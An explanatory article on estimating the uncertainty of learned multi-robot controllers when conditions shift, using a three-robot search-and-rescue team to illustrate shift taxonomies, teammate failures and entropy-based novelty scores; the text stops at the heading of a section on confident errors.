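# Estimating the uncertainty of learned robot controllers when conditions change unexpectedly, with search-and-rescue teams as the example

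## Learned controllers, rescue teams and two kinds of uncertainty

A learned controller chooses a robot's actions using a rule acquired through training, rather than rules an engineer wrote by hand. Engineers usually train these controllers in simulation, where a robot can fail thousands of times without damaging any hardware. Real conditions rarely match the simulation. Smoke, rubble or a broken radio can put a robot in a situation that its training never included, and the controller will keep issuing commands as steadily as before. Uncertainty estimation gives those commands a number during the mission that should rise as they become less reliable. Search and rescue is a hard test for this because a disaster site can change while the robots are inside.

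### What a policy is

Researchers call the trained function a policy. It takes what the robot has observed and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. For a robot that can move north, east, south or west, a neural network typically computes four raw numbers, one per move, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

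Here $o$ is the observation, $z_a$ is the raw number for move $a$, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability of that move. Raw numbers of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The robot then either draws a move at random with those probabilities or takes the most probable one.

The network starts with random weights and improves by trial and error, a process known as reinforcement learning. A simulator runs many missions and pays out a reward that the designers have chosen, perhaps ten points for each survivor found and a small deduction for each second. For every action taken, the training algorithm estimates the advantage: how much better things went after that action than they usually go from the same situation. It then shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. In symbols, it moves the weights in the direction

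$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\, A_t\right]$$

where $J$ is the average total reward per mission and $A_t$ is the advantage of the action at time $t$. Proximal policy optimization, a popular version, also limits how far one round of updates can move the probabilities. Bialas, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Teams to Autonomous Swarms*, used it to train a simulated swarm of search drones.

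The average in that formula covers only missions that the simulator generates. An observation that never occurs in the simulator never enters the average, so training does not specify how the network should respond to it. Softmax still turns any four finite inputs into four positive numbers that add up to one, and it has no fifth output for "none of these". A camera frame full of gray smoke therefore yields a move like any other frame, sometimes with a high probability. Adding a fifth output would not help much by itself, because the network would need examples of the missing conditions to learn when to use it.

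### Three robots, one reward

In an invented example with illustrative figures, three ground robots, A, B and C, search a damaged city block for survivors. The block is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each about 1.5 meters wide. Each robot chooses one of four moves every second for 20 minutes, which makes 1,200 decisions per robot and 3,600 for the team. Each robot's sensors reach four cells in clear air. In the training simulator, the rubble stayed where it was, the air was clear and all three radios worked. During the mission, an aftershock adds rubble in minute 8, smoke halves the sensor range from minute 10, and robot C stops transmitting in minute 14. One human operator watches all three robots.

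The standard mathematical description of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of states $S$, where one state fixes everything that matters at a given second (positions of robots, survivors, rubble and smoke);
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each robot $i$, here four moves each and so $4^3 = 64$ joint moves for the team;
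- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that joint move $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a single reward $R(s, a)$ that all the robots share, so that a survivor found by B counts equally for A and C;
- an observation rule that gives the probability of what each robot senses, which is only its own surroundings plus any radio messages that reach it;
- a time limit, here 1,200 steps.

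"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint move. No robot observes the full state, so each one acts on its own history of observations and moves, $h_i$, through its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The aim is to find the set of policies that together earn the most reward. Computing the best set exactly is feasible only for tiny problems, so engineers usually look for good policies instead, using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several controllers are trained together on a shared reward.

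Training can use information that will not be available on the mission. The simulator holds the full state, so a second network, the critic, can use all of it to estimate how well the team is doing, which helps determine whose move deserved the credit. Each policy receives only what its own robot would sense. After training, the engineers discard the critic and install the policies. This is called centralized training with decentralized execution. As a result, the robots must compute any uncertainty score on the mission from local observations and whatever the radio carries. A less obvious problem is that robot A's policy was trained with teammates that behaved in a certain way, so when C falls silent, A faces unfamiliar conditions even if every cell within its sensor range looks normal.

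### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a robot slips on one in five attempts to cross loose gravel. More training data would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but the controller still couldn't predict whether the robot will slip on the next attempt. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance, is called aleatoric. It can also arise in the choice of action. If two routes around a rubble pile are equally good, a well-trained policy may give each a probability of one half, and further training would not necessarily change those probabilities.

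Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. For example, the smoke in minute 10 cuts the sensor's range from four cells to two, and the policy has no experience of that. Its moves there may be poor, but training on a few thousand simulated missions in smoke would probably fix most of the problem. Relevant data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, and this is the working test for telling them apart. The boundary between them depends on the robot's equipment. A robot with a ground-texture sensor could predict some slips that would otherwise seem random.

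Epistemic uncertainty matters most for warning that conditions have changed. It is also harder to estimate, because a single set of action probabilities does not show whether a near-even split means that the actions are equally good or that the controller has not learned which is better.

### The vocabulary of alarms

A situation is in-distribution when it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution when it does not. The difference is a matter of degree, and many real cases are far from the training data. In *Lessons from the Field*, Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe a robot mission inside a burned-out German chemical plant, where fire had deformed tools, doors and extinguishers. Such objects are rare in existing training datasets, and the researchers expect standard object detectors to do worse on them. But a policy may still work well in an out-of-distribution situation,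 such as one with a wall of an unfamiliar color, so a score that detects novelty well can still predict mistakes poorly.

To turn an uncertainty score into an alarm, someone picks a threshold above which the system acts. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution cases that score above that threshold. At a rate of 1 percent per decision, the three robots would raise about 36 alarms, or one every 33 seconds, in a mission where nothing was wrong.

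Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. The curve plots the share of out-of-distribution cases caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random out-of-distribution case scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Suppose three ordinary moments score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and three moments in smoke score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The smoky moment scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score with an AUROC of 0.95 can still produce more false alarms than one operator can handle at any threshold low enough to catch the smoke in time.

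### How autonomous rescue robots are

In real emergencies, a person usually controls the robot. After the Venezuelan earthquake of June 24, 2026, rescuers sent remotely operated snake robots into the rubble (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026, *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants*). First responders have widely adopted consumer drones, but *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs* reports that trained pilots generally fly them by hand.

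The German plant shows one reason why. A fire there in November 2024 had left an explosive gas in a damaged reactor, and the robot had to open a valve while everyone stayed about 200 meters away. Lichtenfeld and colleagues had a sensor module with mapping and driver-assistance software ready for their robot. They removed it because it had no protection against corrosive air and needed Wi-Fi, which they could not set up over that distance in the time available. Operators drove with three built-in cameras and took about ten minutes to cover a short path to the valve. A drone meant to provide a second view indoors had to turn back for lack of signal. The driver assistance would have helped most where the radio link was poor, but it needed a better link than the robot had.

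How often an operator can step in depends on how detailed the intervention is. *MOSAIC* (2026), a control system for mixed robot teams, lets the operator reorder the mission's objectives, which affects every robot at once, or disable certain actions of a single robot and send it to a given position. The operator can also control a robot's motors directly, but the robot then pursues no task of its own and needs continuous input. One person could plausibly reorder the objectives for three robots every minute or so, but could hardly drive more than one robot at a time. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained a policy to decide when a robot should request an intervention. In simulation and in user studies with real robots, exploration improved while the operator received fewer alerts and had less work. The paper leaves to future work the case where several robots compete for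 one operator's attention, as A, B and C do.

Competitions push autonomy much further than rescue services do. The best-known recent one is the Triage Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which robots find and assess simulated casualties. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for the 2025 event describes runs of under 30 minutes that required full autonomy in darkness, smoke and dust, with some casualties under rubble and others walking about. Fire and tremors were out of scope. Results varied a lot between teams and between the two courses. The top team, DART, scored 536 on one course and 192 on the other, while UAS-DTU scored 109 on the first and 278 on the second. This reversal suggests that neither course was harder for every system and that each system did better in some conditions than others, though two runs per team is little evidence.

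The final followed in November 2026. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) give competitors only general information about the setting in advance, such as a collapsed building after an earthquake, so teams cannot train on the actual course. In one test the robots had 15 minutes to locate casualties on their own, and teams lost points for each report of a casualty who was not there. In another they worked alongside medics, and DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for the final lists a bonus of 15 points for machines that ran autonomously for at least 60 percent of the scenario. A team could earn the full bonus with people in control for up to 40 percent of the time. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, won with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes the scene as an open-air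 market after a simulated tornado, with 54 casualties, some of them trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars.

An autonomous robot team does not necessarily use a learned team policy. Bialas and colleagues compared ground search, drone-assisted search and a swarm trained by reinforcement learning, and the swarm found targets fastest. But they tested the first two outdoors with real rescue teams and the swarm only in simulation, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the swarm would perform in real smoke or wind.

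*Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Active Search with a Team of Aerial Robots* (Tabib, Stecklein and colleagues, 2024) describes how Carnegie Mellon University flew search teams of up to three drones at a test site in Ohio. An operator draws the search area on a tablet and safety pilots launch and land the drones, but the search itself runs without human intervention. When the radio link between two drones was off, the researchers' planner covered ground faster than a simple one that always sent drones to unvisited cells. The researchers' planner includes some randomness, which keeps drones that cannot communicate from all making the same choice. With the link on, the two planners did about equally well. In the last trial, two drones searched 55,500 square meters for two hidden mannequins. They found both, with position errors of 2.9 and 3.6 meters, but also reported two people who were not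 there. Two mannequins are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the trial shows a small team completing an outdoor search on its own.

### Unsure where the survivors are

The "uncertainty-aware" in that title refers to uncertainty about what the map contains, not about the reliability of a controller. The Carnegie Mellon planner is not a trained policy. It keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over what each cell of the map contains, and updates it with every image. To choose a flight, it draws one plausible map at random from the belief and searches for the path that would best recover that map.

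Search planners have long used beliefs of this kind. Banerjee, Ghods and Schneider (2022), in *Multi-Agent Active Search using Detection and Location Uncertainty*, separate uncertainty about whether a detected object is really a target from uncertainty about which cell it is in. Cameras become less reliable with distance and depth sensors misjudge range, so the method widens the belief to allow for both errors.

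A robot can be very unsure where the survivors are while its controller is entirely reliable. This is normal in the first minute of a search, when all 400 cells are open and the surroundings still match training. It is more dangerous for the robot to be confident about where survivors are while its controller is unreliable. Suppose robot B's belief gives a cell three steps away a 5 percent chance of holding a survivor, and its sensor model assumes that a scan at that distance misses a survivor one time in ten and never reports one falsely. If B scans the cell and detects nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 0.5 percent. But if smoke has cut the sensor's range to two cells, the scan carried no information and the probability should still be 5 percent. The belief has become more certain because the sensor could not reach the cell, and the map now marks that cell as very nearly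 cleared.

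## List the changes the team may meet

The designers of robot B could have caught that mapping error before the mission by running the search in a simulator with the sensor range cut to two cells. But testers can't simulate "unanticipated change" without specifying what changes, when, and by how much. The first step is therefore to list specific changes that they can program and measure.

### Five places where a change can start

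Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a good skeleton for such a list. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product of five factors:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action the policy issues, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. A shift means that at least one factor has changed. The first factor matters only at the start of a mission, because every later state comes out of the one before it. For a rescue team, the five places look like this:

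- Starting state: the robots enter a block with twice as much rubble as any training map.
- Observation: dust coats robot A's sensor, so the same corridor produces a different reading.
- Execution of the policy: engineers round the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip, so the same reading produces different action probabilities.
- Dynamics: the floor is wet, and the command to move north more often leaves the robot where it was.
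- Reward: the incident commander wants stairwells searched first, so a different set of moves now counts as good.

Rounding can distort the numbers that an uncertainty score might use. Suppose a policy chooses between two moves with raw numbers of 0.6 and 0.4. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If the robot's chip rounds the raw numbers to 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, so rounding alone makes the policy look more certain.

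Once training is over, the robots cannot detect a change of reward, because the network does not take the reward as an input. After the commander's decision, they would sense the same things and choose the same moves as before. No uncertainty score based on their observations and actions could rise, so a person has to redirect them.

Some cases are hard to classify. Wibowo and colleagues define the action as the command before anything interferes with it, so a slipping track or a sticky motor counts as a change in dynamics. A layout that is fixed when the mission starts belongs to the starting state, and a camera knocked out of position belongs to observation. Moving obstacles count as a shift only if the rule for their movement changes, so obstacles that always move one cell per step do not count.

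Smoke is harder to classify as a change in observation or dynamics. Munoz (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Multi-Agent Navigation in Dynamic Smoke Environments* that smoke impairs visual navigation and onboard sensors, which suggests a change in observation. But Munoz's planner also forecasts smoke density, which makes smoke part of the state, so its arrival would be a change in dynamics. The three robots trained in a simulator without smoke, and the easiest way to reproduce it there is to halve the sensor range, which makes observation the sensible label. The label matters less than recording in the list exactly which setting the tester altered.

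### Before the mission or during it

The same change can happen before deployment or during a mission, and Wibowo and colleagues treat this timing separately from the place. The two can also combine, as when the aftershock in minute 8 creates conditions that training never contained while the robots are already at work. Timing affects what a detector can compare. If the extra rubble was there from the start, the detector can compare its readings only with the training data. After an aftershock, it can also use several minutes of ordinary readings from the same site. But a team that checks conditions only at the entrance will miss the aftershock.

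Some changes leave the observations looking normal. In an example from the same paper, a robot starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. After a shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, so the camera still shows "left" with probability 0.7. A detector that checks only how often each image occurs would miss this shift, even though two of the five factors have changed. The mirroring can show once the robot moves, because the scene then shifts the wrong way.

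Wibowo and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice where a change starts. They trained three standard learning algorithms on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one goal. After 250 of 400 attempts, they changed one of the five factors and let the training continue. When the obstacles began to move, DQN recovered to a success rate of 91 percent by the end, while PPO (proximal policy optimization) ended at 40 percent. When the robot's view was off by one cell along each axis, PPO ended at 90 percent and DQN at 61 percent. No algorithm had the best result on the paper's adaptation score for all five changes, though many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between the five runs.

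These numbers mostly measure relearning, and a rescue robot cannot make 150 more attempts. Evidence on policies that no longer learn comes from older benchmarks that the paper reanalyzes. In one of them, a controller for a simulated two-legged runner was trained without noise and then tested with it. Random noise on the sensor readings cut its total reward by 84 percent, and noise with the same standard deviation on the motor commands cut it by 34 percent, though the same standard deviation does not necessarily mean an equally severe change. In tests with a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G lost about 30 percent of its success rate under drastic color changes and 81 percent under drastic camera changes. A rival method, SGQN, lost about 64 percent under the color changes and 43 percent under the camera changes. A team that tested only color changes would therefore have picked PIE-G,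 which copes worse with a displaced camera.

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also sorts changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the shortest solution longer, as when rubble closes a corridor. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when a wall collapses and opens a way through. A "delta" keeps the length the same but requires something different, such as another key for the same door. The paper also separates changes to objects from changes to what actions do, and changes to one thing's properties from changes in how things relate. Its toolkit for simple grid worlds contains eleven ready-made changes and switches one on at a chosen point in training, without changing the reward.

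Shortcuts are easy to leave off the list because nothing visibly fails. An agent that has learned to fetch a key may keep fetching it after the door is unlocked. Similarly, a rescue robot that missed a shortcut would still reach the survivor, but later than it could have. Shortcuts are a good test of alarms because the site is unfamiliar but the old moves still work, so stopping the robots would waste time.

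### When a teammate changes

A change in a teammate does not clearly belong to any one of the five places. If robot C breaks down, the dynamics change for robot A, because cells that C would have searched now stay unsearched, but for the whole team the change is that one of its three policies is no longer running. It is simpler to give teammates their own part of the list, with entries for robots that are lost, faulty or hostile.

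A team may lose members during a mission, and training a policy in teams of different sizes can help it cope. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) reports simulations of drones that collect data from sensors on the ground. One policy always trained in a team of five and another in teams of one to eight, both without breakdowns. Both then started test missions with five drones, and the simulator disabled drones at random, up to an extreme at which only one survived the first step. As breakdowns became more likely, the success rate of the policy trained with a fixed team size fell sharply, while that of the policy trained with varied team sizes stayed high. Adding breakdowns to the training brought no consistent further benefit.

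Varying the team size takes little effort, so the approach is worth copying, but the result comes from one training run per condition. The simulated drones also had perfect communication, and a failed drone disappeared from its teammates' observations immediately. Robots A and B face a harder problem in minute 14 because they cannot tell whether C has broken down or is still searching but out of contact.

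A broken robot may also stay where it is and block the way or mislead the others. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one unit in a simulated combat game stops moving. The remaining units, which were trained against attacks on their cooperation, regroup around the loss and still win, although the paper illustrates this with only two game scenarios. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) describes a way to train for faults in which the failed agent keeps acting. One program chooses which agent fails and when, and another then controls that agent with random or worst-case moves. This training improved final performance by up to 116.7 percent on one benchmark, and teams failed less often when the faults in testing differed from those in training.

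*AdverSAR* (Rahman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known warning about hostile teammates in search and rescue. Its robots had four possible moves on a 20-by-20 grid, as in the running example. They exchanged no messages but could sense each other within three cells. An adversary earned reward for delaying the others. The researchers tested the teams on a different map from the one used in training, with two placements of the targets. They averaged the number of steps over 12 parallel runs and stopped counting at 18,000.

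| Case | Team in training | Reward in training | Team in testing | Steps, first placement | Steps, second placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Two cooperating robots | Covering new ground | The same | 1,625 | 1,302 |
| II | Three cooperating robots | Covering new ground | Two of them and an adversary | Over 18,000 | Over 18,000 |
| III | Two cooperating robots and an adversary | Mainly finding targets | The same | Over 18,000 | Over 18,000 |
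| IV | Two cooperating robots and an adversary | Covering new ground | The same | 290 | 789 |

The difference in results between cases I and II can't be attributed to the adversary alone, because the robots also trained differently. Those in case I trained as a pair, while those in case II trained as a trio before an adversary replaced one of them. Rahman and colleagues think the main reason for the failure was that the third robot had covered the right side of the map during training, and no robot covered it after the swap. Removing that robot without adding an adversary might have done nearly as much damage. The study did not test two of the three robots without an adversary, which would have settled the question.

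The robots in case III had trained against an adversary and still failed. They went straight to where the targets had been in training, so a change in the starting state probably caused the failure. Case IV is also puzzling, because the team with an opponent finished faster than the team without one in case I. It was over five times faster with the first placement of the targets and about 1.7 times faster with the second. Case I was slow anyway, since two robots that divided the 400 cells perfectly would need about 200 steps. Results from separately trained policies can vary a lot, and the paper gives only an average for each case, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The failure in case II is still striking, because two robots that make 36,000 moves on 400 cells without finding everything must be revisiting the same cells many times. Few rescue teams will meet a saboteur, but a teammate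 with a faulty position estimate could mislead them in a similar way.

*Risk‐aware autonomous search and rescue with multiagent reinforcement learning* (Rahman, Shuvo and colleagues, 2025) combines two changes. In testing, a robot that trained as a member of the team turns against it, and the site may contain obstacles that were absent in training. The study distinguishes obstacles, which a robot can drive around, from pitfalls such as landmines, which end the run of any robot that enters them. Each robot can sense both kinds of hazard in the four neighboring cells. Any list of changes should separate obstacles from pitfalls, because a missed alarm delays a robot by only a few seconds at an obstacle but loses the robot at a pitfall. Combinations of changes matter too, because a disaster can easily bring smoke and radio silence at once, and a team that copes with each alone may not cope with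 both.

### Whether robustness carries over

A long list of changes would be unnecessary if a team that could handle one disturbance could handle the rest. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams for 18 tasks in four simulated settings: robot hands, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic signals and power grids. They used 34 variants of the training settings and five random seeds, and evaluated each trained team under 27 conditions, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

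Six of the 13 disturbances altered what agents observed, six altered their actions and one altered physical properties such as mass. The disturbances to observations and actions were random, greedily chosen to do harm, or learned by an attacker. Each of these three types had a weak version that affected every agent and a stronger one that affected a single agent.

The study measured two abilities for each disturbance. Robustness is how well the team performs while the disturbance lasts. Resilience is how well the team performs once the disturbance is removed, measured in a new run that starts from the state the disturbance left the team in. In the rescue example, robustness is how well the robots search in smoke, and resilience is how well they carry on after the smoke clears. An undisturbed run brought the total to 27 conditions.

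Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated well in undisturbed runs also tended to be robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Robustness to altered actions poorly predicted robustness to altered observations, and how well a team coped with a small disturbance to all agents poorly predicted how well it coped with a large disturbance to one agent. Li and colleagues call such pairs "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that the correlations are weaker across kinds of disturbance than within a kind, not that they are zero. The weaker correlations are still a reason to test each kind separately.

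The study has two gaps that matter for rescue teams. It covers only one family of learning algorithms, and none of its 13 disturbances removes a teammate. In the case closest to losing a teammate, a harmful policy supplies 20 percent of one agent's behavior.

### Can anyone list the unanticipated?

The list can include only changes that somebody has anticipated, so the tests would seem to miss the changes that matter most. Researchers who build self-adaptive systems, meaning software that adjusts itself while running, disagree about how serious this problem is. Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues surveyed 51 of them for *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021). Fifteen said that such systems can deal only with anticipated changes, and 36 disagreed. The 15 argued mainly that a system cannot monitor something that nobody built it to monitor, or cannot respond to it. Several of the 36 said that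 a system can detect the consequences of a change without knowing its cause. For example, a robot can detect that it no longer turns right, whichever part has broken. Two suggested predicting classes of likely change instead of individual changes.

A survey of opinions cannot show who is right, but the point about consequences applies to uncertainty scores. A score only has to rise when smoke makes the controller unreliable, even if it cannot identify the smoke, and it might also rise for a cause that nobody thought of. To estimate how likely that is, the designers should treat the list as a sample of the kinds of change that could occur, tune their system on some kinds, and keep others back for the final test.

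The team should hold back whole kinds of change for testing, not just more severe versions of the changes used in training. If the team has practiced with the sensor range at three cells, a test at two cells is fairly easy, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that success there would reveal little about how the robots would handle a faulty motor. The team should also avoid choosing training settings based on performance under the test disturbances. Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task this way and raised robustness by about 35 percent and resilience by about 60 percent on average, but the gain under a new kind of disturbance could well be smaller.

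For robots A, B and C, an illustrative list might look like this:

| Change | Where it starts | When | What the tester alters | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denser rubble | Starting state | Before | Twice as many blocked cells | Tuning |
| Smoke | Observation | Minute 10 | Sensor range from four cells to two | Tuning |
| Cheaper chip | Execution of the policy | Before | Raw numbers rounded to whole numbers | Final test |
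| Aftershock | Dynamics | Minute 8 | 30 open cells become blocked | Tuning |
| Stairwells first | Reward | Minute 5 | Survivors in stairwells count double | Final test |
| C falls silent but keeps searching | Teammate | Minute 14 | No messages from C | Tuning |
| C stops moving | Teammate | Minute 14 | C stays in its cell | Tuning |
| C reports false positions | Teammate | Minute 14 | Reported position off by five cells | Final test |

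Each row also needs a run without the change, as Wibowo and colleagues recommend, so that the testers can tell how much of a bad result the change caused. Eight changes make 28 possible pairs, so the testers would have to choose which combinations to run. Smoke with a silent teammate is a natural first choice.

People tend to list the changes they already know how to handle, so someone outside the design team should choose which kinds to hold back. Software can also extend the list. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which automatically searches for varied situations in which a trained team makes strategic mistakes. It is based on the idea that such teams overfit to the settings and opponents they trained with. However, the search can only find situations that the simulator can represent. A simulator without water, for example, can't show what the robots would do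 in a flooded basement.

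## Read uncertainty from the controller's action probabilities

Once testers can reproduce smoke or a silent teammate in the simulator, they need an uncertainty score to track while conditions change. The simplest scores come from the policy itself. Robots A, B and C already compute four action probabilities every second, and testers can calculate a score from these without another network or sensor. The score relies on the policy concentrating its probability on one move in familiar conditions and spreading it over several in unfamiliar ones. Training usually produces the first behavior but does not guarantee the second.

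### Four scores from the same probabilities

Action entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \log \pi(a \mid o)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one move has all the probability and has a maximum of $\log n$ when all $n$ moves are equally likely. For four moves, the maximum is 1.39 nats. For example, robot A might give its moves probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 in a clear corridor. The top move contributes 0.06 nats and each of the others 0.08, for a total of 0.29. Among scattered rubble, the probabilities might be 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which give an entropy of 1.28 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of moves, which is about 1.3 in the corridor and 3.6 in the rubble.

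Dividing entropy by its maximum gives 21 percent for the corridor and 92 percent for the rubble. The division matters when the number of available moves varies. If walls leave a robot only two moves and its software rules out the others, entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so an alarm set at 0.8 nats would never sound. *STAPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, addresses the same problem in household tasks. In a kitchen with 32 possible actions, raw entropy was high because there were so many choices. In a state with 16 actions, the agent closed an empty cabinet it had already inspected, and raw entropy was low even though the move was poor. The method therefore compares entropy with its normal level for the same state, which exposed the poor move. This works in training, where an agent can attempt the same state many times. A robot on a mission has no repeated attempts to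 compare, so dividing by the maximum is more practical.

Two other scores are even simpler. The first is one minus the top probability, which is high when no move stands out. The second is the gap between the top two probabilities. A smaller gap means more uncertainty, because the top two moves are closer to equally likely.

| Action probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Share of maximum | One minus top | Gap between top two |
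|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.29 | 21% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 92% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 57% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.18 | 85% | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The scores agree on the first two rows but not on the last two. The policy is less certain in the bottom row according to entropy, where the remaining probability is spread over three moves, but less certain in the row above according to the other two measures, where two moves are tied. When the policy has only two moves to choose from, all four scores rank every situation in the same order.

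"Entropy" can have other meanings in search papers. In *ERPPO*, Lee and Cho (2026) train drones to search at sea and use entropy to measure how ambiguous the object detector's output is. This entropy could be high even when the drone's policy assigns nearly all its probability to one action.

### What training does to entropy

For a softmax policy, a training step on move $a$ with advantage $A$ changes the raw number of each move $j$ by

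$$\Delta z_j = \eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[j = a] - \pi_j)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the bracketed 1 counts only for the move that the robot took. If the advantage is positive, that move's raw number rises and the others fall. Take the earlier raw numbers of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which give an entropy of 0.95 nats. With an advantage of 1 for the top move and an unrealistically large step size of 1, the top probability rises from 0.64 to 0.76 and entropy falls to 0.77 nats. If the second move had that advantage instead, entropy would rise slightly, to 1.02 nats, because probability would be moving away from the favorite.

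As training goes on, the controller comes to favor good moves, and entropy falls more than it rises. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer screens, cites measurements from four training algorithms, including PPO, in which entropy fell throughout training for this reason. Lower entropy also leads to further falls, because the policy tries fewer alternatives. Entropy doesn't always fall, though. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes language-model agents whose entropy surged during training because penalties for bad attempts also made similar good attempts less likely.

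All these updates use observations from the simulator, so training never rewards the controller for spreading probability evenly across actions in smoke. In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) call a standard network's output "undefined" for inputs outside its training data.

Softmax can hide a warning sign, as Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*. It discards the overall level of the raw numbers, so 12, 11, 10 and 9 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the numbers, which can grow on strange inputs. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their outputs keep growing in proportion to the input far from the training data. If an unusual reading doubled the raw numbers from 2, 1, 0 and −1 to 4, 2, 0 and −2, the top probability would be 0.86 and entropy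 would drop from 0.95 to 0.46 nats, making the policy look more certain because the input was stranger.

### The CoinRun experiment

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) ran the classic test of entropy as a novelty detector in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player runs and jumps past pits, obstacles and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train a policy on a few and test it on others. The policy receives only a 64-by-64-pixel color image.

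The researchers trained 40 policies with PPO, each on four levels for 2.5 million steps, and kept the eight whose reward settled at the maximum of 10. Each of these then played its four training levels for about 30,000 steps and new levels for about 10,000. The researchers used two thirds of the images from the training levels to fit three detectors that examine only the images, not the policy. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and reconstructs unusual ones poorly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, are trained to distinguish real data from artificial outliers. The final test used the remaining images from the training levels and all the images from the new levels, about 10,000 of each.

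| Detector | Median AUROC over eight runs |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the finished policy | 0.63 |

Entropy fell during training, as expected, but the finished policies were still poor detectors. Their AUROC ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.76, so an engineer with a single trained policy could not know in advance how well it would detect new images. The barely trained policies ranged only from 0.71 to 0.78. However, the detector with the highest AUROC is not necessarily the best alarm. In one run the autoencoder caught more than 40 percent of the new images with no false alarms, which a team with one operator might value more than a higher average AUROC.

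Surprisingly, a policy that could hardly play the game was better at recognizing new levels. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that matter for reward, which may be less useful for spotting novelty. Alternatively, the first update may have lowered entropy slightly on the four training levels, and further training may then have lowered it almost as much on new levels, since all levels have similar pits and enemies. The first update used only about 17,000 steps of experience and can't have lowered entropy much, but a slight drop would be enough because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

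If the second explanation is right, the finished policies' low score is partly a good sign. A policy that has learned to jump pits should be confident at a pit in a new level. The test counts every image from a new level as out-of-distribution, even if the policy handles it well, so it measures how well novelty is detected, not mistakes. A rescue team could save the early network and, with little extra effort, run it next to the finished one as a novelty detector. But the early network's entropy describes its near-random choices and would not show directly whether the finished controller is about to make a mistake.

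### Confident errors

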